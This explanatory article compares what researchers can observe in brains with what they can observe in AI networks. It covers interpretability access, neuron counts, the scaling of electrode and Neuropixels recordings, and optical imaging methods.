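# How much of a brain can be observed, compared with an AI model: neural recording, connectomics and the observability gap

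## What can be observed in an artificial network and in a brain

A brain and an artificial neural network both consist of many elements that affect one another through connections. Neuroscientists study brains by recording nerve cells in living animals and by mapping the connections between cells after the animals die. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained AI networks produce their outputs, study those networks by reading the numbers that make them up. Anyone who has a network's files can read every value in it at every step of its operation, as often as they like, while a neuroscientist gets a small, noisy sample of a brain for a limited time. This difference in what people can measure is the observability gap.

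A second difference, in who has access, complicates the comparison. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, mostly keep the files private, so most researchers who want to study those models can't inspect them. The difference between what a frontier company's staff can do with its models and what outside researchers can do is called the model access gap. Brain data, meanwhile, are becoming more open. Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome Project Page* offers a downloadable map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, and FlyWire lets visitors explore the wiring of a female fly's brain. A student with a laptop can now inspect more of a fly's wiring than of a leading chatbot's. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of the Cosyne neuroscience conference, describes tutorials on shared archives of brain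 recordings.

### The parts of the two kinds of network

A neuron, or nerve cell, collects signals from other neurons along branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal down another fibre, the axon. In most neurons that signal is a spike, an electrical pulse about a millisecond long. One neuron affects another through a junction called a synapse. An excitatory synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to spike, and an inhibitory synapse makes it less likely. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, at the level of single synapses.

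An artificial network borrows the outline of this. Its units, which researchers also call neurons, are small calculations. A typical unit takes the values *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on from the units that feed it, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a fixed function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The result *y* is the unit's activation, and it changes with the input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed across inputs. The full table of weights gives the wiring and the strength of every connection. A positive weight corresponds roughly to an excitatory synapse and a negative one to an inhibitory synapse.

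The parts of an artificial network correspond only loosely to those of a brain. No single number describes a synapse. *Understanding Foundation Models* (2024) points out that synapses involve numerous biochemical processes and keep adapting, while a model's links stay fixed after training unless someone fine-tunes it. A neuron isn't a simple unit either. *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings* (2019) notes that brains communicate by spikes and artificial networks by abstract rates. An activation is therefore more like an average level of firing than any single event in a cell. Some neurons hardly spike at all. In the millimetre-long worm *C. elegans*, most neurons are thought to signal through graded changes in voltage.

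How much biological detail matters to a brain's computation is an open question. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes a range of models used to simulate brains. Neuron models range from units that add up their input and fire at a threshold to equations that track individual ion channels, and synapse models range from a static weight to rules under which strength depends on past spiking. The choice of model bears on the observability gap because a complete record of a brain's spikes and synapses might still omit part of its computation, whereas an artificial network's weights, activations and architecture make up all of its computation.

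### Olah's six advantages

In November 2018, David Barrett, Ari Morcos and Jakob Macke reviewed methods used to study both kinds of network in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*. They listed information that researchers can get from an artificial network but not from a brain, including the activity of all units for any stimulus, the complete weights and the full history of training. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a longer and plainer account in his note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (March 2021). He says at the start that he knows little about neuroscience, then describes six advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists.

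Olah first notes that a neuroscientist can record only some neurons, has limited control over which ones, and can show an animal only so many stimuli. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every unit's response to millions of images without recording noise, and can return to exactly the same units if the first attempt missed something.

Olah argues that even a complete connectome would not show whether a connection excites or inhibits (its sign), or how strongly. An artificial network's files contain all of this, and a patient reader can sometimes work out an algorithm directly from the weights. The gap has since narrowed for sign, though strength is harder to determine. In *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, Petkova, Januszewski and colleagues (2025) mapped some 30 million synapses in a larval zebrafish and inferred the sign of 21 million of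 them.

The third advantage is shared weights. Many image-recognition networks apply the same small filter at every position in a picture, so the units that detect a given edge in different places are copies of one another, and understanding one is enough to understand them all. Olah estimates that sharing often reduces the number of distinct units in early vision by a factor of 10,000 or more. Human V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual signals, has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, have about 1,000 unique units even on a generous definition of "early", few enough for a small team to examine one at a time. This ratio of 150,000 to one should not be generalized to brains and AI as a whole, because it concerns one stage of one image network and counts units instead of weights. AlexNet, an image network from 2012 with only eight layers,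 had 60 million parameters, according to Barrett and colleagues.

Olah's fourth point is about telling cause from correlation. A unit that responds to photographs of dogs might detect the head, an ear, or just fur. To find out, a researcher starts with an image of random noise, calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. Whatever appears in the final image is there because it made the unit respond more, although Olah notes that the constraints researchers add to keep such images legible also affect the result. A whole dog's head suggests a head detector, while a lone eye suggests an eye detector. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by optimising images for an artificial stand-in for a biological neuron. Olah doubts that this establishes cause as firmly, since an image may contain things that excite the stand-in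 but not the real cell.

Researchers can also intervene more precisely in an artificial network than in a brain. Optogenetics makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that neuroscientists can temporarily switch them on or off, and Olah considers it a major advance. But *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that the more finely patterned forms of optogenetics have seen limited adoption, and that neuroscientists have only very limited means of reshaping a circuit's activity. Anyone with an artificial network's weights can set a unit to any value, delete it, or change a single connection. Olah cites work in which researchers removed trees and windows from an image generator's pictures by deleting units, and other work that made a game-playing agent unable to see one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

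The last advantage is that everybody can study the same model. Two neuroscientists who study mice work with different animals, and even one neuroscientist soon loses access to a given neuron, because probes come out, animals die and cells change. Olah and his colleagues at other institutions all know that unit 447 in layer 4c of the standard InceptionV1 detects cars, so they can build on one another's findings about individual units. Olah adds that nobody has to weigh an animal's suffering against the value of the experiment.

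### Access is not yet understanding

All six advantages concern evidence, but a lack of evidence is only part of the difficulty. Olah's later essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled computer program, in which every instruction is present but in a form that people cannot easily read. Barrett and colleagues argued that if networks remain hard to understand despite simple units and full access, then better tools for probing brains are necessary but not sufficient. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) adds that with perfect data, experimenters can no longer blame gaps in an explanation on something they failed to record.

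Full access at least lets researchers discover that an intuition is wrong. Morcos, Barrett and two co-authors measured how selectively each unit in an image classifier responded to one category of picture, then deleted units to see how much accuracy fell. They found little relation between a unit's selectivity and the accuracy lost by deleting it. Highly selective units, which would have interested a neuroscientist recording with an electrode, mattered no more than the others.

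Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe two further problems in studying both artificial networks and brains. Information that can be decoded from a set of neurons may play no part in what the system does. And an intervention can show that a part matters without showing what it does. For example, when experimenters suddenly silence a brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing disrupted the song by disturbing circuits downstream.

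The brain may be easier to interpret than an artificial network in one respect. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* cites work suggesting that artificial networks represent information in a more tangled form than brains do, and that the brain's division into specialised areas could help interpretation. This is a reason to treat the observability gap separately from any gap in understanding, since closing one would not necessarily close the other.

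### Seven measures of observability

Olah's list supplies most of what a comparison needs. Shared weights add no measure of their own, since they only reduce the number of units to examine, and optimised inputs are a kind of intervention from the outside. Time has to come in from elsewhere. An artificial network computes in discrete steps and its owner can read the values at each one, so the question of speed never arises for Olah, whereas a spike is over in a millisecond and many instruments are slower than that. The measures are these:

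- Coverage: the share of a network's neurons whose activity one can record at the same time.
- Time resolution: how finely the recording separates one event from the next.
- Wiring: how completely one knows which neurons connect to which.
- Connection strength: how well one knows the sign and size of each connection's effect.
- Intervention: how precisely one can activate, silence or change chosen parts and watch the result.
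- Repeatability: whether one can return to the same network in the same state and run the test again.
- Sharing of the same specimen: whether other researchers can examine that very network, and not merely another of its kind.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much coverage matters. *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings* used small artificial networks as stand-ins for a brain circuit and found that recording a small, fixed subset of neurons was not enough to recover the network's function, even on a simple task. Barrett and colleagues cite more hopeful theoretical work, in which a small number of measurements is enough to decode the activity of many neurons if that activity follows a few common patterns. The two results are probably compatible, because decoding what a population currently represents is easier than reconstructing how it computes. Alignment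 researchers who look to the brain for mechanisms mostly want to know how it computes.

AI researchers have less of an advantage in sharing what they study than they did when Olah wrote. Everyone who opens the male fly map sees the same neurons of the same fly. The map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. Researchers can no longer record from that fly because it is dead.

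### Three observers of an AI model

Olah assumed a model that people can download, such as InceptionV1. Without the model's files, all six advantages are weakened or lost. How much of a current model someone can observe therefore depends on whether they have its files.

Staff at the company that made a model can have white-box access, meaning they can read and change its weights and activations. They may also have the record of its training and models that the company has not released. Users of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, also have white-box access to it, though usually without the training data. Everybody else has black-box access, meaning they send inputs and read outputs through a chat window or a programming interface. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) mentions such interfaces as a barrier to direct probing, although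 it also treats easy editing as a mark of artificial systems.

Someone who can use a model only through its interface is worse off than a neuroscientist on several of the seven measures, because they cannot see activations or wiring, or silence a single unit. They can still try a great many inputs, for as long as the company keeps the model unchanged. According to the attendee mentioned earlier, Olah told neuroscientists in a keynote at the 2026 Cosyne conference that language models are easier to study than brains. The attendee agreed and gave access to all the weights as one reason. The claim is right for Olah's colleagues and for anyone with an open-weight model, but not for a neuroscientist who wants to look inside a model that only its maker can open.

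### How many neurons there are to observe

Coverage is a fraction, and the denominator varies enormously between the animals that neuroscientists study.

| Animal | Neurons | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | whole body |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | brain |
| Fruit fly, adult female | 139,255 | brain |
| Fruit fly, adult male | 166,691 | brain and nerve cord |
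| Mouse | roughly 100 million | brain |
| Human | about 86 billion (61 to 99 billion) | brain |

The fly figures are the most reliable for any brain of that size, because people checked the neurons that software had traced. The female count comes from FlyWire and the male count from *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), the preprint of a paper published in *Cell* in September 2026. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the male count includes the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord.

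The worm and zebrafish figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues. For the fish, Petkova and colleagues found 187,053 cell bodies in the brain, spinal cord and nearby ganglia of one seven-day-old larva, and classed 116,000 as neurons because software had linked at least one synapse to each. They call the neuron count a lower bound because the software did not attach branches to every cell. The mouse figure is rougher still, since it is inferred from Zanichelli and colleagues' statement that a million neurons make up about 1% of the animal's brain.

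The widely cited figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that, given how much the four brains varied, the data support only an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five elderly women, which used the same counting method, gives 61 to 73 billion, and Goriely found no clear explanation for the difference. This uncertainty hardly matters for coverage, because a recording of a thousand neurons would capture only between one in 61 million and one in 99 million of the neurons in a human brain.

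## Recording with electrodes: how fast the number of neurons has grown

Coverage depends on how many neurons an instrument can record at once and how many the brain contains. Electrodes are the oldest instrument for recording single neurons, and they can time spikes to the millisecond. In the 1950s, an electrode experiment typically recorded one neuron. The largest experiments now record a thousand or more, mostly in mice, and neuroscientists disagree about how fast that number is growing.

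### How an electrode detects a spike

When a neuron spikes, charged particles cross its membrane and change the voltage in the surrounding fluid for about a millisecond. An extracellular electrode sits in that fluid and measures the change. The signal is small and fades quickly with distance. *Ultra-high-density Neuropixels probes improve detection and identification in neuronal recordings* (Ye, Shelton and colleagues, 2025) reports background noise of 10 to 13 microvolts (millionths of a volt) in mouse brains, and treats a spike as detectable out to the distance at which it falls below 30 microvolts. For a substantial fraction of the recorded signals, that distance was less than 20 micrometres, roughly the width of a cell body.

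Electrodes also pick up slower waves of voltage that many cells produce together, and software filters these out. Each electrode still detects spikes from several nearby neurons, and each neuron's spikes usually show up on several electrodes. Working out which neuron produced which spike is called spike sorting.

Sorting is possible because a neuron's spikes look nearly the same every time. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024), a review of recording methods and theory, gives the idea as an equation:

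*v*ₙ(*t*) = Σₐ Σᵢ *T*ₙₐ(*t* − *t*ₐᵢ) + *η*ₙ(*t*)

Here *v*ₙ(*t*) is the voltage on electrode *n* at time *t*. The template *T*ₙₐ is the shape that a spike from neuron *a* has on that electrode, *t*ₐᵢ is the time of that neuron's *i*-th spike, and *η*ₙ is noise. The software must find both the templates and the spike times from the voltages alone.

The software starts by picking out events that stand well above the noise and grouping those with similar shapes. The centre of each group becomes a provisional template. It then slides the templates along the recording to find more spikes that match, updates the templates, and repeats. A neuron can't fire again for about a millisecond after a spike, which provides a check on the groups. If a group contains spikes closer together than that, it probably mixes two neurons.

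This check doesn't catch every error. Software can also split one neuron into two or miss spikes. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* describes the problem as "not fully solved" and adds that different analyses are sensitive to different errors. Merging two cells may have little effect on predictions of a mouse's movements from a whole population, but it could ruin a study of how one of those cells affects the other.

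Urai, Doiron and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior*, found no consensus on how to sort spikes and noted that people still had to correct much of the output by hand. Researchers can test a sorting program by placing a second electrode right beside a cell to record when it really fired, but they can do this for only a few cells. Artificial networks don't need such tests, because each activation is already labelled with the unit that produced it.

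Electrode recordings also favour neurons with large or frequent spikes, which can distort conclusions about a whole brain area. Urai and colleagues describe an experiment in which only about 18% of the neurons recorded in a mouse's V1 responded to striped patterns. Another electrode study used a wider set of images and found that up to 70% responded. A separate group then showed mice the same wider set and recorded about 60,000 neurons with calcium imaging, which films a fluorescent sign of neural activity. Many did not respond to visual stimuli. The electrode studies had probably overestimated the responsive share, because neurons that hardly fire produce few spikes for the software to sort.

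### Estimates of the doubling time

Several groups were recording from pairs of neurons by the 1960s, and in the early 1990s engineers built arrays of 100 silicon needles for the cortex. For *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* (2011), Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and plotted the largest number of neurons recorded at once against time. They found that this number had grown roughly exponentially, doubling every 7.4 ± 0.4 years, as Musacchio recounts in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

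Stevenson and Kording forecast that, if the trend continued, physiologists would record around 1,000 neurons at once within about 15 years. They were right, and according to *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons*, recordings of that size are now almost routine in many brain areas and animals.

Stevenson's group maintains a public dataset of these records and asks colleagues to send in any it has missed. The group's page, *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, still gives a doubling time of about seven years. The dataset begins around 1950, although according to the page, the earliest simultaneous recording was made in 1929 from a nerve in a frog's leg.

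Other estimates of the doubling time are shorter. In April 2021 Patrick Mineault reported on his neuroscience blog, xcorr, that Stevenson had revised the figure to six years. To see whether growth was speeding up, Mineault fitted the electrode data that Urai and colleagues had released with a model that gives more weight to large counts, most of which are recent. This gave a doubling time of 4.5 years. When he let the doubling time change over the decades, the curve matched the early data better and put the current doubling time at 3.6 years, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 3.7. Stevenson reanalysed the data with slightly different models and got 4.5 to 5.6 years.

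That interval is almost certainly too narrow. Mineault's model is a Poisson regression, which allows only for the scatter around the trend that random counting would produce. Laboratories' results vary for many other reasons, such as the animal, the brain area and the sorting software. For optical recordings, Mineault abandoned the Poisson model because the data were too scattered.

The evidence that growth has sped up is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate. Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrode recordings went from a few hundred neurons in 2008 to several thousand in 2025. Growth from 300 to 3,000 in 17 years would mean doubling about every five years, and growth to 5,000 would mean doubling about every four. But these counts are approximate, and *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* finds essentially the earlier pace over the last decade. Much of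 the disagreement is about which curve to fit to similar data.

### Extrapolating to a whole brain

If researchers can record *N*₀ neurons in year *t*₀, and the number doubles every *T* years, then the number in year *t* is:

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^((*t* − *t*₀)/*T*)

Reaching a target of *N* neurons therefore takes *T* × log₂(*N*/*N*₀) years. A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Going from 5,000 to 70 million is a 14,000-fold increase, or about 13.8 doublings, which takes about 96 years at seven years per doubling and 83 years at six. Reaching the human brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 24 doublings.

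| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Years to a whole mouse brain | Years to a whole human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | Stevenson and Kording, rounded | 96 | 168 |
| 6 years | Stevenson's later estimate | 83 | 144 |
| 4.5 years | Mineault's constant-rate fit | 62 | 108 |
| 3.6 years | Mineault's accelerating fit, held at its 2021 rate | 50 | 87 |

The estimate depends less on the starting point than on the doubling time. If the number doubles every seven years, starting from 1,000 neurons instead of 5,000 adds 16 years, and assuming that a mouse's brain has 100 million neurons adds about three and a half. Urai and colleagues estimated that it would take two decades to a century before every neuron in a mouse could be recorded. The lower end of that range presumably reflects the faster growth of optical imaging.

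The arithmetic is correct, but the trend behind it is weak evidence about the distant future. Stevenson and Kording tracked the largest recordings of each period, so their line reflects the best-equipped laboratories, and a typical laboratory may be well behind. The data also mix very different kinds of recording. A patch of retina can lie flat on an array of electrodes, which lets researchers record a large fraction of the cells that send its output to the brain, whereas an electrode in a mouse's cortex pushes through tissue and detects only the cells beside its path. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* describes how "recording from N neurons" came to mean different things as methods diversified, so a plot of the largest *N* against time omits important differences between recordings.

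The formula also holds only if no physical limit stops the growth. Stevenson and Kording listed tissue displacement, toxicity and lack of space among the obstacles. They also pointed out that extrapolations in computing had once sounded just as absurd. That is a fair reason not to dismiss the trend, but electrodes, unlike computer chips, have to work without killing the tissue around them.

### Neuropixels probes

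Much of the recent growth comes from Neuropixels, a family of silicon probes made with the same methods as computer chips. The first version, published in 2017, has a shank 10 millimetres long and 70 by 20 micrometres in cross-section. The shank has 960 recording sites, the small metal contacts that touch the tissue. The probe has 384 channels to carry signals out, so the experimenter chooses up to 384 sites to record from at once. Electronics on the base of the probe amplify and digitise the signals, which keeps noise down. With two of these probes, the developers recorded more than 700 well-isolated neurons at once from five brain structures in an awake mouse.

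Neuropixels 2.0 is smaller and lighter than its predecessor. Its four-shank version has 5,120 sites but still only 384 channels. *Multiregion neuronal activity*, a review of recordings that span several brain areas, describes one arrangement in which these channels cover a patch of tissue 750 micrometres wide and 720 deep.

The probe also helps with recording repeatedly from the same animal. According to the Simons Foundation (2021), Anna Lebedeva of University College London recorded from some mice with 2.0 probes for more than 300 days. The probe may still drift relative to the cells over that time, so experimenters have to confirm that a neuron recorded today is the same one they recorded last month. Other groups have used flexible polymer electrodes to follow the same neurons for weeks or months while an animal learns.

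Neuropixels Ultra, which Ye and colleagues described in 2025, has more tightly packed recording sites. It has 6,144 of them, each 5 micrometres square, with centres 6 micrometres apart, and again records from 384 at a time. In ten recordings from mouse visual cortex, it recorded an average of 147 neurons, of which 44 responded reliably to images.

The University of Washington's *Probe powerfully records neural circuits during behavior*, a press release, reports that Ultra detected twice as many brain cells as other Neuropixels versions. That claim rests on a narrower comparison. Ye and colleagues used their Ultra recordings to compute what a probe with the site layout of version 1.0 would have measured in the same place, so the two layouts were compared on exactly the same spikes. Ultra detected more than twice as many neurons that responded reliably to images, and 1.7 times as many when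 the neurons also had to pass strict tests of isolation.

Ultra's close spacing limits its reach, with 384 active sites covering less than 0.3 millimetres along the shank in the densest arrangement. The spacing also reveals signals that other probes can miss, some of which come from axons instead of cell bodies. To identify the axonal signals, Ye and colleagues applied a drug that silences local cell bodies but leaves axons from elsewhere active. Of 175 signals, 23 remained, and all 23 had a small spatial extent. The neuron count from a denser probe can therefore include neurons whose cell bodies are elsewhere in the brain.

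The Quad Base version of Neuropixels 2.0 instead increases the number of channels to 1,536, while keeping the four shanks and 5,120 sites. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) put two of these probes into each of six mice that had learned to follow a moving water spout with their tongues. Over 40 sessions they recorded an average of 1,139 neurons at once. When they discarded channels to imitate a standard 2.0 set-up, the average fell to 285.

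| Probe | Sites | Channels | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropixels 1.0 (2017) | 960 | 384 | more than 700 with two probes |
| Neuropixels 2.0, four shanks | 5,120 | 384 | 285 in Chang and colleagues' simulated set-up |
| Neuropixels Ultra (2025) | 6,144 | 384 | 147 on average with one probe |
| Neuropixels 2.0 Quad Base (2026) | 5,120 | 1,536 | 1,139 on average with two probes |

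The last column is not a fair ranking of the probes, because the experiments differed in brain area, sorting software and standards for accepting a neuron. The Quad Base and Ultra experiments both yielded a little over one neuron for every three channels, even though Ultra's sites are far denser. This suggests that the number of channels limits how many neurons a probe can record. Adding channels is the surest way to record more neurons, but each channel needs wiring and electronics.

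Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 123,000 probes at the Quad Base's yield. If their shanks are as thick as those of the 2017 design, the shanks' total volume would be about 15 times that of the brain. Engineers are also adding other components to the shank, such as the light sources for optogenetics in Neuropixels Opto.

### Neurons pooled from 139 mice

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number. The researchers belong to the International Brain Laboratory, whose members agree to run the same experiment in the same way. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice on one task. A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel with its front paws to bring the pattern to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct turn, and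 a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a wrong one.

The pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for stretches of 20 to 100 trials. On some trials it was invisible, so a mouse could do better than chance only by using what it had learned about the likely side. The mice chose correctly on about 59% of these trials, so they had learned the bias.

The laboratories inserted Neuropixels probes 699 times, following a grid over one half of the brain. They reached 279 of the more than 300 areas that anatomists distinguish in a mouse brain. Every laboratory also recorded from one common location in every mouse, to check that results agreed. Activity related to an upcoming movement appeared almost everywhere, while fewer areas carried information about the visual pattern.

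The paper's abstract gives a total of 621,733 neurons, or 889 per insertion, but this total includes signals that the software could not separate into individual cells. After strict quality checks, 75,708 well-isolated neurons remained, which is 12% of the total, or 108 per insertion.

Those 75,708 neurons were pooled from multiple sessions and multiple mice. Most sessions used two probes, and two average insertions yield about 216 well-isolated neurons, roughly one in 320,000 of the neurons in a mouse's brain. *Complete brain activity map revealed for the first time* (International Brain Laboratory, 2025) calls the result the first complete activity map of the brain. "Complete" is defensible as a rough description of the areas covered, but it would be badly wrong as a description of the neurons, since even the pooled total is only about 0.1% of the number in one mouse.

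Pooling recordings of different areas in different mice works well for some questions, such as which areas become active before a movement, but poorly for finding out how neurons act together. Urai and colleagues give the example of an animal's level of engagement, which makes many neurons fluctuate at the same time. In a recording of one neuron, that fluctuation looks like random noise.

Recording neurons in separate sessions reduces the number of pairs whose joint activity researchers can study. One recording of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs, while four separate recordings of 250 neurons contain only 124,500 in total. Chang and colleagues found a similar loss in their data when they looked for pairs in which the past activity of one neuron helped to predict the activity of the other. One session with all eight shanks of two Quad Base probes revealed more of these links than four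 simulated sessions with two shanks each, although the total number of channels was the same. Such links are statistical and don't prove that one neuron drives the other, but researchers can't look for them between neurons recorded in separate sessions.

*Inpainting the Neural Picture* describes a model trained to infer the activity of brain areas that a recording session missed. The researchers took one session from each of 20 mice in the brain-wide map and chose eight brain areas, of which each session covered between three and seven. They trained the model on all the sessions and tested it by hiding an area that the probes had recorded. Such a model may be useful, but its predictions about missing neurons can't count towards coverage.

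### Single neurons in people

Recording single neurons in people requires surgery, so researchers work with patients who already need an operation or have agreed to an experimental implant. Zanichelli and colleagues write that human recordings are confined to clinical settings and extremely small volumes of tissue. Ye and colleagues note that researchers have used Neuropixels probes in people. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, better ways to follow the same cells over long periods are helping researchers study language and other abilities specific to humans.

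Brain-computer interfaces are the other main source of recordings. Surgeons place an array of electrodes in the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, and software turns the activity there into commands for a cursor or a robot arm. Utah arrays, which are grids of needles, have hundreds of channels, while devices from companies such as Neuralink and Paradromics have up to thousands. If each channel records about one neuron, which is a reasonable rule of thumb, the largest of these devices would record thousands of neurons, nearly all in a few small patches of cortex.

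## Recording with light: from whole small brains to a million mouse neurons

Electrodes detect only nearby cells, so even the largest electrode recordings cover just a few thousand neurons. Microscopes can record most of a larval zebrafish's brain, or about a million neurons in a mouse. But most of these recordings sample each neuron only once or twice a second, while a spike lasts about a millisecond. Faster optical methods can detect single spikes, but in mice they have so far recorded only a couple of hundred neurons at a time.

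### From a spike to a pixel

Most optical recording is calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a fluorescent protein, usually a version of GCaMP. When a neuron spikes, calcium flows into the cell and binds to the protein, which then glows more brightly under a laser, and a microscope films the glow.

This signal is indirect and slow. Calcium in a cell can rise within a millisecond but takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to fall, according to *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013), and the protein responds even more slowly. For GCaMP6s, a common version, *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution* (Demas, Manley and colleagues, 2021) assumed a rise time of 200 milliseconds and a decay time of 550. A spike becomes a glow that takes most of a second to fade, and the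 glows from closely spaced spikes overlap. According to *Toward an integrative neurovascular framework for studying brain networks*, calcium signals can't clearly separate two spikes less than about one second apart. Software can estimate the underlying spikes if the microscope samples fast enough.

Software also has to turn the film into one trace per neuron. It corrects for movement of the tissue, works out which pixels belong to each cell body, and combines their brightness. Some cells contain more of the protein than others, so the software expresses a cell's brightness *F* relative to its resting brightness *F*₀:

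Δ*F*/*F* = (*F* − *F*₀) / *F*₀

The trace shows roughly when a neuron was more active than usual, but not how many spikes it fired. However, researchers learn exactly where each neuron is and can restrict the protein to chosen cell types.

### Light sheets and two-photon microscopes

The number of neurons a microscope can film depends heavily on whether the brain is transparent. A larval zebrafish's brain is translucent and about 1 millimetre long, 0.5 wide and 0.3 deep (Böhm, Wang and Kawashima, 2026, *Voltage imaging in zebrafish using high-speed light-sheet microscopy*). A light-sheet microscope shines a thin sheet of laser light into it from the side, so only one plane of the brain glows. A camera facing the sheet photographs the whole plane in a single exposure. The sheet then moves to the next depth, covering the whole brain in a few dozen planes.

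This doesn't work in a mouse, because brain tissue scatters visible light after 25 to 200 micrometres. Neuroscientists instead use two-photon microscopes, whose infrared lasers penetrate further. The fluorescent protein lights up only if it absorbs two infrared photons at almost the same moment, which happens only where the laser is focused. Any fluorescence that reaches the detector must have come from that point, however much it scattered on the way out.

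The drawback is that the microscope has to scan the tissue point by point. If the time per point is fixed, scanning twice as many points means measuring each half as often. In ordinary two-photon microscopes, the scanning mirrors limit the speed because they have mass and take time to turn. *FACED 2.0 enables large-scale voltage and calcium imaging in vivo* (Zhong, Natan and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual rate as tens to hundreds of flat images per second, and fewer volumes per second.

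### A million neurons in a mouse

Light beads microscopy, which Demas and colleagues introduced in 2021, greatly reduces the time per point. Their laser fires 4.7 million pulses per second. A set of mirrors splits each pulse into 30 copies, each focused at a different depth, about 16 micrometres apart. The copies arrive 6.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) apart, which is about as long as GCaMP's fluorescence lasts, so the light's arrival time at the detector shows which depth it came from. Thirty copies of 4.7 million pulses give 141 million points per second. The deeper copies carry more power to make up for scattering.

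The researchers also tested how far apart the points could be. They took images in which people had marked the neurons by hand and removed more and more pixels until the software began to miss cells. The software worked with gaps of up to about 5 micrometres, and spacing the points out left more time to image new tissue.

| Neurons recorded | Volume (millimetres) | Spacing of points | Passes per second |
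|---|---|---|---|
| 70,275 | 2 × 2 × 0.5 | 2.8 micrometres | 6.7 |
| 207,030 | 3 × 5 × 0.5 | about 5 micrometres | 4.7 |
| 1,065,289 | 5.4 × 6 × 0.5 | about 5 micrometres | 2.2 |

The last two rows show the trade-off, as the volume slightly more than doubles and the rate falls by slightly more than half. The largest recording lasted nine minutes and spanned both hemispheres of a mouse's cortex. Earlier methods that split a laser in this way had reached only 12,000 neurons, according to The Transmitter's *'Light beads' method images activity across the mouse brain*.

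A million neurons is about 1% to 1.5% of a mouse's brain, and the exact count is less certain than its order of magnitude. The largest recording yielded about 66,000 neurons per cubic millimetre and the middle one about 28,000, although both came from mouse cortex. Differences between animals may explain some of the gap, but the count also depends on the software's threshold for counting a faint flicker as a cell. The mice in these two recordings made GCaMP only in neurons that use glutamate, the main excitatory signalling chemical, so the recordings include no inhibitory neurons.

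Recording more neurons changed what researchers could find. In a follow-up study, Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University, which developed the method, asked how many independent patterns, or dimensions, it takes to describe the activity of up to a million neurons. Fenz (2024), in *New microscopy tech answers fundamental questions in neuroscience*, reports that more than 90% of the dimensions that stood out from noise had no connection to the mouse's movements or to what it sensed. Nobody knows what these patterns do. Vaziri suspects that earlier studies found simpler activity because they recorded too few neurons. If he is right, a small sample seems less likely to represent the whole population in mouse cortex, because that depends on activity following a few common patterns.

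### Whole brains of worms, flies and fish

Coverage comes close to complete only in small transparent animals. In *C. elegans*, the best recordings cover about half of the 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which researchers filmed some 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, recording about 150 neurons in each worm's head 1.7 times a second. A crawling worm bends constantly, which makes it hard to tell which neuron is which, but researchers can now breed worms whose neurons carry colours that identify almost every cell.

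In fruit flies, calcium imaging reaches tens of thousands of neurons. Light-field microscopy is faster and uses an array of tiny lenses to capture a whole volume in one snapshot. *Snapshot 3D at the speed frontier*, a 2026 review, traces its use from immobilised worms and zebrafish larvae to mouse cortex and freely moving animals. *NOSA, an Analytical Toolbox for Multicellular Optical Electrophysiology* describes a recording of voltage across a fly's whole brain at 200 snapshots per second. But separating a brain's neurons is harder than covering its volume. In *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate that a light-field snapshot of a whole larval zebrafish brain blurs details smaller than about 3 micrometres, which is too coarse for such closely packed cells.

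The larval zebrafish is the only vertebrate whose whole brain researchers can film at single-cell resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues put the best coverage at about 80%. They state that, as of September 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once at single-neuron resolution.

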